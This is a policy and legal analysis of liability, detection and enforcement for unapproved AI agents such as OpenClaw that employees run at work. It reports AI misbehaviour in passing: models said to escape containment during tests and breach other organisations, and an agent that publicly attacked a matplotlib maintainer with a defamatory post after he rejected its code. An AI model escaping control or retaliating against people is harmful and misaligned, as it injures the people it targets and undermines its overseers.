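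Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. Each of the company's actions would carry a digital certificate naming its owner. If the recruiter set up an A-corp for her agent, the certificate would name her, but a court would still have to decide whether she had acted in the course of her job. Their larger aim is to give AI agents assets to lose, so that the agents themselves respond to the threat of liability. They argue that holding only principals liable would be like letting a violent shop worker go free and suing only the shop. The comparison is less useful for the recruiter's agent, because it owns nothing and she can delete it in a minute.

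Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that opposes legal personhood for AI. Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents sometimes have no such person behind them, but the recruiter's agent does, so making it a legal person would add little except another possible defendant without money.

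### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The recruiter used the agent, and arguably modified it when she wrote its instructions, so she can't use this defence. The firm can't use it either if her use counts as the firm's.

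AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new claim. The applicants still have to prove a tort, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. The firm can also still argue that the recruiter acted on her own. That argument concerns a human employee's independence, so the ordinary rules on scope of employment decide it. In variant C, it would be the firm's most important argument, and the firm would hardly need the defence that the statute removes.

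### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* notes that the directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances they must presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

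The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Under its recitals, non-profit organisations generally don't act commercially when they supply such software, but charging a price is commercial, and so is taking users' personal data for most purposes. The OpenClaw Foundation charges nothing and by default collects almost no data, so it is probably exempt. A company that builds free software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in the whole product, including the free part. Microsoft could therefore be liable for a defect in Scout that came from OpenClaw's code, even though the maintainers wouldn't be.

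An employer might also count as a manufacturer under the directive. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and "putting into service" covers first use in the course of a commercial activity. A firm that has a recruiter assemble an agent for its hiring could meet both conditions. As with the AI Act's definition of a provider, it is less clear whether a firm that had banned the agent would qualify.

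The point makes little practical difference to the two accidents. The directive compensates individuals for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Under the recitals, pure economic loss, discrimination and infringements of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves. The engineer therefore has no claim. An applicant might have one if the leak revealed an illness and the distress made her clinically depressed, but the others would have to rely on data protection law.

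In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. In most claims against the user of a high-risk system, the claimant would first have had to show that the user had broken certain duties under the AI Act, such as the duty to follow the system's instructions. Applicants would therefore have needed to know whether the recruiter or the firm had those duties. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

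The withdrawal keeps the dispute over who counts as the deployer largely out of compensation claims, but it also makes those claims harder for applicants to win. They must prove under national law that carelessness caused their loss, often without seeing the agent's logs. Herbosch argues that shifting the burden of proof would encourage developers and deployers to keep careful records. Even without such a rule, he argues, a defendant that didn't monitor the agent may struggle to show that it was diligent. A firm that didn't know about the agent will have few records of what it did.

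### Claims so far

No court appears to have ruled yet on harm done by an AI agent that an employee ran without permission. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, calls responsibility for an agent's actions the main legal question now emerging. The incidents that have attracted the most attention involve AI developers. Stan (2026), in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped containment during tests and breached other organisations, and that nobody can yet say who is liable. The companies were running those tests themselves, so they can't blame an employee for installing a forbidden tool.

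Few cases exist, but employees' agents can do harm that never leads to one. The engineer received an ordinary rejection from the firm's address, and nothing in it gave her a reason to call a lawyer. The 300 applicants may learn of the leak if the firm notices it and tells them. Even then, if the firm settles quickly or its insurer pays, there will be no judgment for others to cite.

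## Whether employers and regulators can find these agents

A rejected applicant usually can't tell that an AI agent read her CV, so somebody else has to find the agent before anyone can enforce the law against its deployer. The recruiter's firm is best placed to find it, but may not be looking for it. Regulators have wide powers to inspect companies but need a reason to inspect this one.

### How common unapproved use is

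Many employees use AI at work without permission. Most surveys ask about AI tools in general, however, so the answers mainly describe chatbots.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses random sampling, reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Only 49% said their organisation had integrated AI, and 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. These questions don't cover whether employers had permitted employees' use of AI. An earlier Gallup report, quoted by HR Dive, took a similar gap as a sign that some employees used personal tools or didn't know their organisation's AI strategy.

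Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Of these, 58% intentionally used AI at work, and almost half admitted to using it inappropriately. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) reports from the same study that 57% hid how they used it. The 57% includes people who presented AI-written text as their own, which an employee can also do with an approved chatbot.

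Technology vendors, which have a commercial interest in the subject, have asked about permission more directly. In the security vendor BlackFog's survey of 2,000 employees in the UK and the US, 49% used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from the identity software company Okta, gives a similar figure of 52%. The figure was lower in the computer maker Lenovo's survey of 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries, where up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* (2026).

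The highest figure comes from a May 2026 survey by the careers site Resume Now. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) reports that 76% of the 1,020 respondents had used AI tools they found themselves. Those tools weren't necessarily forbidden. 41% of respondents said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance, so many of them may have had no rule against using their own.

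MIT's Project NANDA found that employees used personal chatbot accounts at more than 90% of companies, while only 40% of companies had an official subscription, according to Fortune (2025). Both figures are shares of companies, so they don't show what share of employees use personal accounts.

Managers seem to underestimate the practice. Okta also surveyed 292 executives, and 90% were confident they could see which AI tools their organisation used.

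### Agents are harder to count than chatbots

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees have used unapproved AI agents for work. According to the report's notes, this figure comes from an online survey of 1,725 data security leaders in July and August 2025. It may be these leaders' estimate of what staff do, since the survey didn't sample ordinary employees. The survey also ended three months before the first version of OpenClaw appeared. Microsoft sells products for controlling agents.

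In a BlackFog survey question closer to the recruiter's case, TechIntelPro reports that 51% had connected unapproved AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. Only 49% used unapproved tools at all, so the 51% may be a share of those users rather than of everyone surveyed. The figure would also include people who connected a chatbot that can read a calendar but can't act on its own.

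Measurements from employees' computers avoid some of these problems. *Agentic AI Adoption Surges* (2026), from another security vendor, Cyberhaven, separates AI services used in the browser from applications that run on the device and can act for the user. In June 2026, 37.7% of employees at Cyberhaven's customers used the browser services, up from 34.2% in December 2025. In May, 60.5% of developers used the on-device applications, about twice the share of a year earlier. Use of one of these applications, Claude Desktop, grew more than thirteenfold between January and June, though from a small base.

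Cyberhaven counts approved and unapproved use together, and developers are probably much more likely than recruiters to run such software. Smaller companies have the problem too. Employee use of AI in the browser was higher at companies with 100 to 1,500 staff (42.3%) than at larger ones (31.5%).

The security vendor Bitdefender (2026) found in its data from business networks that employees had installed hundreds of OpenClaw agents directly on company machines. This is direct evidence of what the recruiter does, but the number is small compared with the survey figures.

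Interest in OpenClaw has also fallen since then. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that most of the add-ons listed in its registry in June 2026 dated from just two months. By the end of their study, new listings and work on the core software were declining. In September, Lin (2026) conceded in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's own blog, that the actual deployment of agents that run continuously "remains limited". Unapproved open-source agents therefore exist but are probably much rarer than unapproved chatbots, which are very common. None of these figures gives a reliable percentage for such agents.

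### Installations visible from the internet

Researchers can count some OpenClaw installations from outside because the owners have opened them to the internet. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 21,639 installations on 31 January 2026, found by searching for the title of OpenClaw's control page. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, for the security firm Bitsight, reports more than 30,000 observed between 27 January and 8 February.

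Other counts were much higher. The security firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the number had passed 135,000 by 12 February, but lower counts had appeared the same day. The rise was so fast that it probably owed more to the method of counting than to new users.

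The gap between reported and confirmed installations was even wider in late March. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats reports of more than 500,000 installations facing the internet. But *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) says Censys confirmed only 63,070 live installations on 31 March. The lower figure is more credible because each of those machines had responded to a probe. In October, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of an Axios article, put the number of exposed control panels at over 54,000. The number of exposed AI systems of all kinds had meanwhile grown by 63% in nine months, according to Censys (2026).

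These counts are useful for security, but they don't measure unapproved use at work. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a scan would miss the recruiter's agent. Many of the machines a scan does find may belong to hobbyists. The full list would give a regulator tens of thousands of internet addresses but wouldn't show which agents were ranking job applicants.

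### Bans and what they achieve

In February 2026, the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot restricted the use of OpenClaw at work. In March, Chinese authorities moved to keep it off office computers at state-owned companies and government agencies. The Dutch data protection authority only issued a warning.

Bans seem common elsewhere too. Lin writes that most organisations' IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Lin bases this on feedback from organisations rather than a survey. The claim appears in an announcement of a version of OpenClaw designed to overcome their objections, though people promoting a product have little reason to exaggerate how many customers refuse it.

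There is little evidence about whether bans work. TechRepublic's *OpenClaw, the Fastest-Adopted Software Ever, Is Also a Security Blind Spot* argues that they don't, because employees adopted cloud services and mobile devices before their IT departments were ready and will do the same with agents. The comparison is plausible, but it is an opinion. CyberDesserts attributes the fall in exposed installations after February partly to public scrutiny and security warnings. Some owners evidently acted on the warnings, although they may only have closed their agents to the internet and kept using them.

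A ban probably works better if the firm also offers an approved alternative. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight when no approved option existed. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* predicts that enthusiasts will experiment whatever they are told, and advises companies to give them a safe way to do it. A recruiter with an approved tool for sorting applications would have less reason to install her own. The firm would then know which system it was using and have a supplier to ask for instructions.

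### What an employer can see

In *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, Perry (2026) treats OpenClaw as a problem of privileged access, meaning access through accounts with unusually wide powers. This is helpful because a firm can check who has access to its systems even if it doesn't know which programs its employees run.

An employer can keep a list of the programs installed on computers it manages and search for ones it hasn't approved. The security company Token Security recommends such checks, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The company also recommends reviewing the permissions that outside software holds for email, chat and document services, and revoking those that give broad access without approval. Forrester suggests watching for traffic to model companies from unexpected machines, and for unapproved automation that spans several systems.

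Spending can also reveal an agent. An agent makes many calls to a model for each task, so a recruiter who connects one to the firm's subscription may use far more of it than her colleagues do. If she expenses her own subscription instead, the finance department may learn about the agent before the IT department does.

| Where the firm looks | What it may find | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
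| Computers it manages | The agent's software | Which tasks the recruiter gives it |
| Its own network | Traffic to a model company | Whether she is using an agent or a chatbot |
| Permissions for the mailbox | Outside software she has let in | What the software does with the applications |
| Bills and expense claims | Payments for a model, or unusually heavy use | Anything she pays for herself |

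A 200-person firm can do much of this without specialist staff. Its email administrator can usually list the outside applications that employees have connected and require approval for new ones. This is the most useful check for the recruiter's agent, because the firm owns the mailbox even if the recruiter uses a personal laptop.

After finding the agent, the firm still doesn't know what the recruiter uses it for. The simplest way to find out is to ask her, and she will be more willing to answer if the firm doesn't punish everyone who admits to using an agent. The firm could also check its hiring records for signs, such as 40 rejections sent within a minute.

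Microsoft recommends a central register of all agents, including unapproved ones, and the power to restrict or quarantine them. A register is sensible for known agents, but it can list only those that the firm has found or employees have declared. Cyberhaven more usefully warns that many companies track which AI services their staff use in the browser but have no comparable view of what runs on the device and how much access it has.

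### Where the employer's view ends

Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* points out that employees whose firm bans OpenClaw on work machines can still have it on their personal devices. In variant D, where the recruiter uses her own laptop and account, the firm can't list the programs on the laptop or see the bill for the model. It can still check the mailbox's permissions and access records. Those may not be enough to identify the agent because, according to ClawBeat, such agents act on the employee's behalf and give the IT department no obvious place to register or manage them. The firm sees even less of the freelancer in variant E, who uses her own equipment and may have copies of the applications.

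The law also limits how closely an employer may monitor employees. In Europe, monitoring usually involves personal data, so the GDPR applies. The employer needs a legal basis, has to tell employees about the monitoring and may not collect more data than it needs. An employer can fairly easily justify listing the programs on work computers, but would find it much harder to justify recording everything on the recruiter's screen to learn what she asks the agent.

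These limits apply even if an employer bans private or unapproved tools. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a company had forbidden personal use of its equipment, then read an employee's private messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts hadn't established whether he knew the extent of the monitoring in advance or whether the company could have used a less intrusive method. The recruiter's firm should therefore announce its checks and start with permissions and installed software before it reads anyone's messages.

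In Germany, an employer with a works council, the elected body that represents employees, generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This can include software that searches for unapproved agents. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court ruled that a works council could not veto a company's decision to let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company couldn't see what employees did in those accounts.

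American employers have more freedom to monitor employees, but some states require notice. In New York, private employers must tell new employees in writing if they monitor email or internet use. This requirement doesn't stop employers from checking work accounts, and the notice may discourage some employees from connecting an agent to them.

An employer that searches for these agents can take on new duties under the AI Act, which lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. A program that only reports unapproved software probably isn't covered. One that uses AI to score employees on how suspiciously they behave might be, and the employer could then be the deployer of a high-risk system.

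### The powers of market surveillance authorities

If the firm doesn't find the agent, a public authority might. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities will enforce most duties on high-risk systems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, these authorities can demand documents and data, inspect business premises without notice, and take samples of a product to test or reverse-engineer. Under certain conditions, they can also obtain a system's source code. If they find an infringement, they can require corrective action, have the system withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines.

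Many of these powers come from the EU's general product safety rules and suit products that companies sell, such as a toaster that an inspector can buy in a shop and test. The recruiter's combination of model, add-ons and instructions isn't for sale, and there is no second copy to test elsewhere. OpenClaw's source code is public, but it wouldn't show an inspector how the recruiter uses the agent. For that, the inspector would need the recruiter's instructions, the agent's logs and the mailbox.

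The power to enter premises is also harder to use in a home than in an office. If the recruiter counts as the deployer and runs the agent on her own laptop at home, an authority would have to rely on national law to enter, and national law normally protects homes much more strongly than offices.

The authorities will also learn about some systems without asking, because providers of high-risk systems have to register them in an EU database. A software company that sells a recruitment tool will probably register it, but a recruiter who assembled an agent and doesn't realise she may be its provider won't. The database will therefore be least useful for the agents that are hardest to find in other ways.

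### Whether the fines reach individuals

Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices. For breaches of a deployer's or provider's main duties, the limit is €15 million or 3%. The higher figure normally applies, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower one. If the recruiter's 200-person firm has a turnover of €30 million, it could pay at most €2.1 million for a banned practice and €900,000 for failing to supervise a high-risk agent.

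Individuals can be fined. The percentages apply only "if the offender is an undertaking", which implies that some offenders aren't. An authority could still fine the recruiter for neglecting a deployer's or provider's duty only if she held that role. It is less clear whether she would need to hold either role to be fined for a banned practice, because Article 5 doesn't say whom it binds.

Read literally, the limits would allow a fine of up to €15 million for an employee, far more than for her firm, because she has no turnover and isn't a small company. The freelancer in variant E runs a business, so she benefits from the rule for small companies and, with a turnover of €60,000, would pay at most €1,800. Penalties have to be proportionate, so no authority could reasonably fine an employee millions. The fines of about €1,500 that German police officers received for misusing databases are a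 better guide than the €15 million limit.

When it sets a fine, the authority must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, what precautions the operator took and how the authority learned of the infringement. A firm that looks for agents, finds one and reports it should therefore face a smaller fine than a firm whose agent the authority learns about through a leak. This partly offsets the incentive not to look, although not for a firm that believes nobody will find out.

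Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets no fine for neglecting AI literacy under Article 4 or for omitting a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, though member states can set their own penalties for both. Deployers can't be fined for breaching their duties for high-risk systems until those duties apply, which for recruitment is December 2027.

### How many people will be looking

Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing in mid-2026 or later, describe them as still settling these authorities' structure and size. A German draft law from September 2025 proposed 100 posts for the national authority. Those staff would also run a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under supervision, and a service desk to answer companies' questions. Germany has over three million businesses, so even if all 100 staff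 only did inspections, each would be responsible for about 30,000 businesses.

The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, close to its target of 140. It mainly supervises general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendments, it is also responsible for AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. OpenClaw and the model in the recruiter's agent come from different organisations, so the national authority would supervise her agent. If she used Claude Desktop, which Anthropic builds on its own models, the AI Office would supervise it instead. An applicant who wanted to complain couldn't be expected to know which authority was responsible.

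More staff would help the EU's AI Office oversee the companies that make models, but even a much larger office would not spend its time on what one employee has connected to a mailbox. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people to implement the AI Act. Low pay makes recruitment difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

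Data protection authorities are better prepared for agents that individuals run at work, because they have years of experience with employers and don't have to decide who deployed the agent.

### US attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

In Texas, the attorney general enforces the state's AI law and must provide a website for complaints. If a complaint alleges a violation, the attorney general can demand information about the system's purpose, data, outputs and known limitations. A firm that didn't know about the agent couldn't provide any of this when the demand arrived. It would normally have 60 days to correct the violation. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the firm could have corrected but didn't, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it can't correct.

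Colorado's attorney general will work in a similar way from 2027. Attorneys general have more experience investigating businesses than the EU's new authorities, which they can also use under consumer protection law. But they have many other responsibilities, including fraud and opioid cases, and few voters will ask them to inspect a 200-person firm's hiring software.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices without identifying a deployer. In 2023, it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to look for shoplifters without taking reasonable precautions against false matches. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. The FTC could take a similar view of a firm that told applicants their data was safe and then let unvetted software read all of it.

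In the Rite Aid case, however, the company had chosen to install the system. The FTC would find it harder to call a practice unfair if the firm had banned agents, enforced the ban seriously and still missed one. It also can't usually fine a company for a first violation of the general rule on unfair practices, so it more often issues an order about future conduct. The agency is much better suited to pursuing a vendor with thousands of customers, or a large employer with a pattern of carelessness, than one recruiter.

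### Why cases will start with a complaint or an incident

An authority can't inspect every office, the recruiter's agent appears in no register, and an internet scan would miss it. Most cases will therefore begin with a report. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a particular outcome. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act creates no private right of action, so a rejected applicant can't sue the deployer for breaching it.

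People affected by these agents may have nothing to report, which makes it hard to enforce rules through complaints. New York City relies mainly on complaints to enforce its law on automated hiring tools, and an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025 found that the city had received only two in about two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one that wasn't complying. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, so the low number of complaints doesn't show that violations are rare. Open-source agents that employees run themselves may be even harder to find, because the tools in the audit had been bought and these agents may have no purchase record.

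A colleague is more likely than an applicant to notice the agent. EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act, and companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal channel for reports, so the recruiter's firm needs one. If a colleague reports the agent there, the firm learns about it before any authority does and can no longer say it didn't know. If the firm does nothing, its case becomes much like variant B.

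An accident can also reveal the agent. If the agent sends 300 applications to a stranger and the firm notices, the firm normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. The authority will ask how it happened, and the firm will trace it to the agent on the recruiter's laptop. The wrong rejection of the engineer would not alert the firm or the authority in this way.

Authorities will catch agents that leak data or send embarrassing messages sooner than agents that quietly make bad decisions, even though the deployer's duties on oversight and notice mainly concern those decisions. An authority could reduce this bias by asking a sample of employers how each reached its last 50 rejections. It wouldn't need to know about any agent beforehand, but it would need staff that most authorities don't yet have.

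### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

An incident can also reveal an agent without revealing who runs it. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, recognised the work as AI-generated and rejected it. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

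The agent's post about Shambaugh ran to about 1,100 words and included obvious factual errors, he writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent later published an apology. Its operator did not come forward until mid-February, and stayed anonymous even then. The operator called it a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. It was an OpenClaw agent with its own accounts, and it used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

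The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. The operator said they supervised the agent mostly through very short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh can't verify the operator's account. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human pretended to be an agent.

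This wasn't a workplace case. The operator seems to have acted as a hobbyist, so the AI Act's exception for personal, non-professional activity might apply even if an authority learned the operator's name. But the case is a good test of the first step in enforcement, identifying the operator. Shambaugh knew that an agent had harmed him, had the text and had the skill to analyse the account's activity hour by hour. He found clues to the operator's location and background, which he chose not to publish, but he still couldn't name the operator. An authority might have got further by ordering the companies that hosted the account and the models to hand over their records, if it had power over those companies and they had kept the records.

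The recruiter's applicants know which firm rejected them but not that an agent was involved, whereas Shambaugh knew about the agent but not who was running it. The proposed identifiers for agents would have helped him most. An applicant would benefit only if the identifier appeared in her rejection, and a recruiter hiding the agent from her own manager would have little reason to include it.

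## Whether the duties should rest on someone other than the deployer

If authorities seldom find agents like the recruiter's, and her firm may not know it has one, lawmakers could put the duties on somebody who is easier to identify or who knows more. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

1. A deployer's duties work only if an identifiable party knows that it is the deployer.
2. When individuals adopt agents on their own, there is often no such party.
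3. Rules that attribute employees' use to the employer don't solve this problem.

If all three are true, rules built on the deployer fail for these agents. Each contains some truth, but each also claims too much.

### Whether the deployer has to know

A firm can know that an agent ranks its applicants without knowing that this makes the firm a deployer. An authority can still fine the firm, because ignorance of the law is rarely an excuse. The premise is more plausible if it is about knowing that the agent exists.

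Even then, it is true of only some duties. The firm can't assign anyone to oversee an agent it doesn't know about, but it can still train its staff and restrict access to the mailbox.

A duty can also influence people who don't yet know of a particular problem. A restaurant owner is responsible when a cook leaves chicken out overnight, even if the owner didn't know about it. The owner does know that cooks make such mistakes, and so trains them and checks the fridge. Unapproved use of AI is now common enough that an employer can be expected to take similar precautions.

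### Whether anyone knows

Somebody at the firm knows about the agent in variant A, where the firm approved it, and in variant B, where the manager says nothing. The freelancer in variant E knows about her own agent, and it is reasonable to expect someone who runs a business to learn the rules that apply to it.

Variants C and D are harder. The recruiter knows all about the agent but probably doesn't realize that she may be its deployer. The firm could get legal advice but doesn't know there is anything to ask about. So the party that knows about the agent is an individual who may be hiding it. The premise better fits the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, because that agent's operator never gave a name.

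The word "often" may also be too strong, because unapproved chatbots are very common but open-source agents that employees install themselves are probably much rarer. Many firms buy recruitment software under contract and know what they have. If lawmakers dropped the deployer's duties because of the recruiter's agent, they would release those firms too.

### What attribution to the employer achieves

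The firm doesn't learn about the agent just because the recruiter's use is treated as the firm's, and it can't correct a breach it hasn't noticed. To that extent, the third premise is right.

The best reply is that employers are already responsible for much that employees do out of their sight. They pay for the harm caused by employees' careless driving and remain responsible for personal data that employees mishandle. The law puts these losses on employers partly because they can reduce the risk and afford the compensation, and they can do both without watching the employee.

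Attributing employees' agents to the employer also gives it a reason to look for them. If a firm has a deployer's duties whether or not it knows about an agent, it can limit the breach only by looking.

The strength of this incentive depends on the chance of being caught. Let *p* be the yearly probability that an authority discovers the agent, *F* the fine and *c* the yearly cost of precautions that would prevent the breach. A firm that cares only about fines will take the precautions if

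*p* × *F* > *c*

Suppose the precautions cost €2,000 a year. At the maximum fine of €900,000 for the recruiter's firm, they pay for themselves if *p* is above about 1 in 450. At a fine of €50,000, which seems more realistic for a first offence, *p* has to exceed 1 in 25. No authority is likely to inspect 1 in 25 firms a year. Fines alone therefore give the firm little reason to take the precautions, although the risk of a data leak or a discrimination claim gives it more.

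Duties tied to a particular system therefore work badly when the employer doesn't know about the system, but this doesn't show that the employer is the wrong party to hold them. Whether someone else would do better depends on what they can see and change.

### The many-hands problem

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which several parties shape what an agent does but none has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the term in 1980 in writing about the moral responsibility of public officials, and later authors applied it to computer systems. The problem is worse when several agents interact, because no single party can collect the information needed to understand the risks. As a first step, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies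 already report under the AI Act.

They also criticise the Act for regulating models and systems as separate objects, when an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. They want regulators to pay more attention to those surroundings, watch how agents behave over time, and rely less on reports that companies file before a product goes on sale.

This criticism fits the recruiter's agent well, since its risk comes more from its connection to the applications mailbox than from anything in OpenClaw's code. But pooling reports wouldn't reveal her agent, because nobody has reported it. Her case also differs from the usual many-hands problem because one person, the recruiter, has a fairly complete view of how the agent is used. But she lacks the expertise to judge the risks, an organisation to manage them and a reason to tell anyone.

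The table compares seven alternatives or additions to the present rules.

| Alternative | Who would act | What they can see | Variants it would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for model companies | The company whose model the agent uses | The text the agent sends to a hosted model | A to E with a hosted model; none with a local one |
| Duties for framework maintainers | The OpenClaw Foundation and contributors | Almost nothing about individual users | A to E, but only through the software's design and defaults |
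| Rules for the layer that coordinates agents | The supplier of a general-purpose agent | Its own product, and its use if the supplier hosts it | Mainly A, if the firm buys a finished product |
| Identifiers or registration | Whoever runs the agent, and services that demand an identifier | Which agent acted, and for whom | A; the others only if a service demands an identifier |
| Laws for large developers | The largest model companies | Their own models | None directly |
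| Insurance | The insurer of the firm or freelancer | What the policyholder discloses | A to D through the firm's policy, unless it excludes unapproved use; E through the freelancer's own |
| A rule that work use is the employer's use | The employer | Its computers, accounts and mailbox | A to D; E only if the firm directs her use of the agent |

### Model companies

A company that hosts the model may receive both the applications and the recruiter's instruction to rank them. *Case Study* (2026), a guide by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) to using OpenClaw safely, warns that users may not realise what data their agent passes on. The hosting company could warn the recruiter that ranking applications is a high-risk use, ask who is responsible for it, or refuse the request.

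It could also help an authority stop an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that market surveillance authorities can in some circumstances ask third parties to restrict access to the APIs people use to reach an AI system. An authority that knew which account the agent used might be able to have that account cut off without finding the recruiter's laptop.

Some risks are also easier to deal with in the model than in each agent. Gardhouse and colleagues give the examples of reproducing sensitive training data and generating prohibited content. But whether a shortlist is fair depends on the job and the applicants, and the model company knows little about either.

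The main objection is that the company sees text without its context. The recruiter sends the same instruction whether her firm approved the agent or banned it, so the company can't tell variant A from variant C. A researcher testing the model for bias might also send much the same text. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to question its users and examine far more of their correspondence, which many people would consider worse than the original problem. A recruiter could avoid the questions by running a local model. When someone uses models from several companies, as the operator in the matplotlib case did, each company sees only some of the text.

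A more modest duty would require model companies to share information. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, point out that a deployer who becomes the provider of a high-risk system needs facts about the model, such as how its maker handled the training data. EU negotiators removed model companies from the duty to cooperate in such cases, and Hacker and Holweg would put them back. The July 2026 amendment made that duty more detailed but doesn't appear to have extended it to companies that supply only a model. Hacker and Holweg's proposal would help a firm that had approved the agent and wanted to assess it, but it would do little in variant C, because a recruiter who is hiding an agent is unlikely to ask for technical documentation.

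### Framework maintainers

OpenClaw's maintainers can't see who uses it to rank applicants, but they decide how it behaves when first installed. Osmond and Jego argue that regulators should focus on developers' decisions about an agent's tools and data access. OpenClaw's maintainers make these decisions first, by setting defaults that the recruiter can then change.

Default settings matter because many users never change them. In May 2026, IMDA described OpenClaw's settings as permissive. For example, the agent stored its logs in a temporary folder that the computer emptied at every restart, so a recruiter who kept that default could lose within a day logs that a deployer must keep for at least six months. If the maintainers set the agent to save logs permanently by default, they would preserve evidence for applicants in all five variants, even when the agent used a local model.

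The maintainers could also make the agent ask for approval before it sends anything to an outsider. IMDA recommends building such checks into the system, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. IMDA also acknowledges a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The recruiter installed the agent to save time, and if she has to approve 200 rejections one by one, she may switch the check off.

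A heavier legal duty could also drive away volunteers, who already have plenty to do. By late April 2026, a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, more than 100 of them rated high in severity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, offers a possible compromise. Under the Act, organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but authorities can't fine them. Lawmakers could ask a body like the OpenClaw Foundation to provide safe defaults and clear warnings on similar terms. That would make the recruiter's agent less likely to leak the applications, but it wouldn't give the rejected engineer notice or a human review.

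### The layer that coordinates agents

Complex tasks often involve several agents. One may read CVs, another may compare them with the job description, and a coordinating agent may divide up the work, pass information between them and decide when to ask a person. Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should shift towards this coordination, called orchestration, because mistakes there can spread to every agent under the coordinator.

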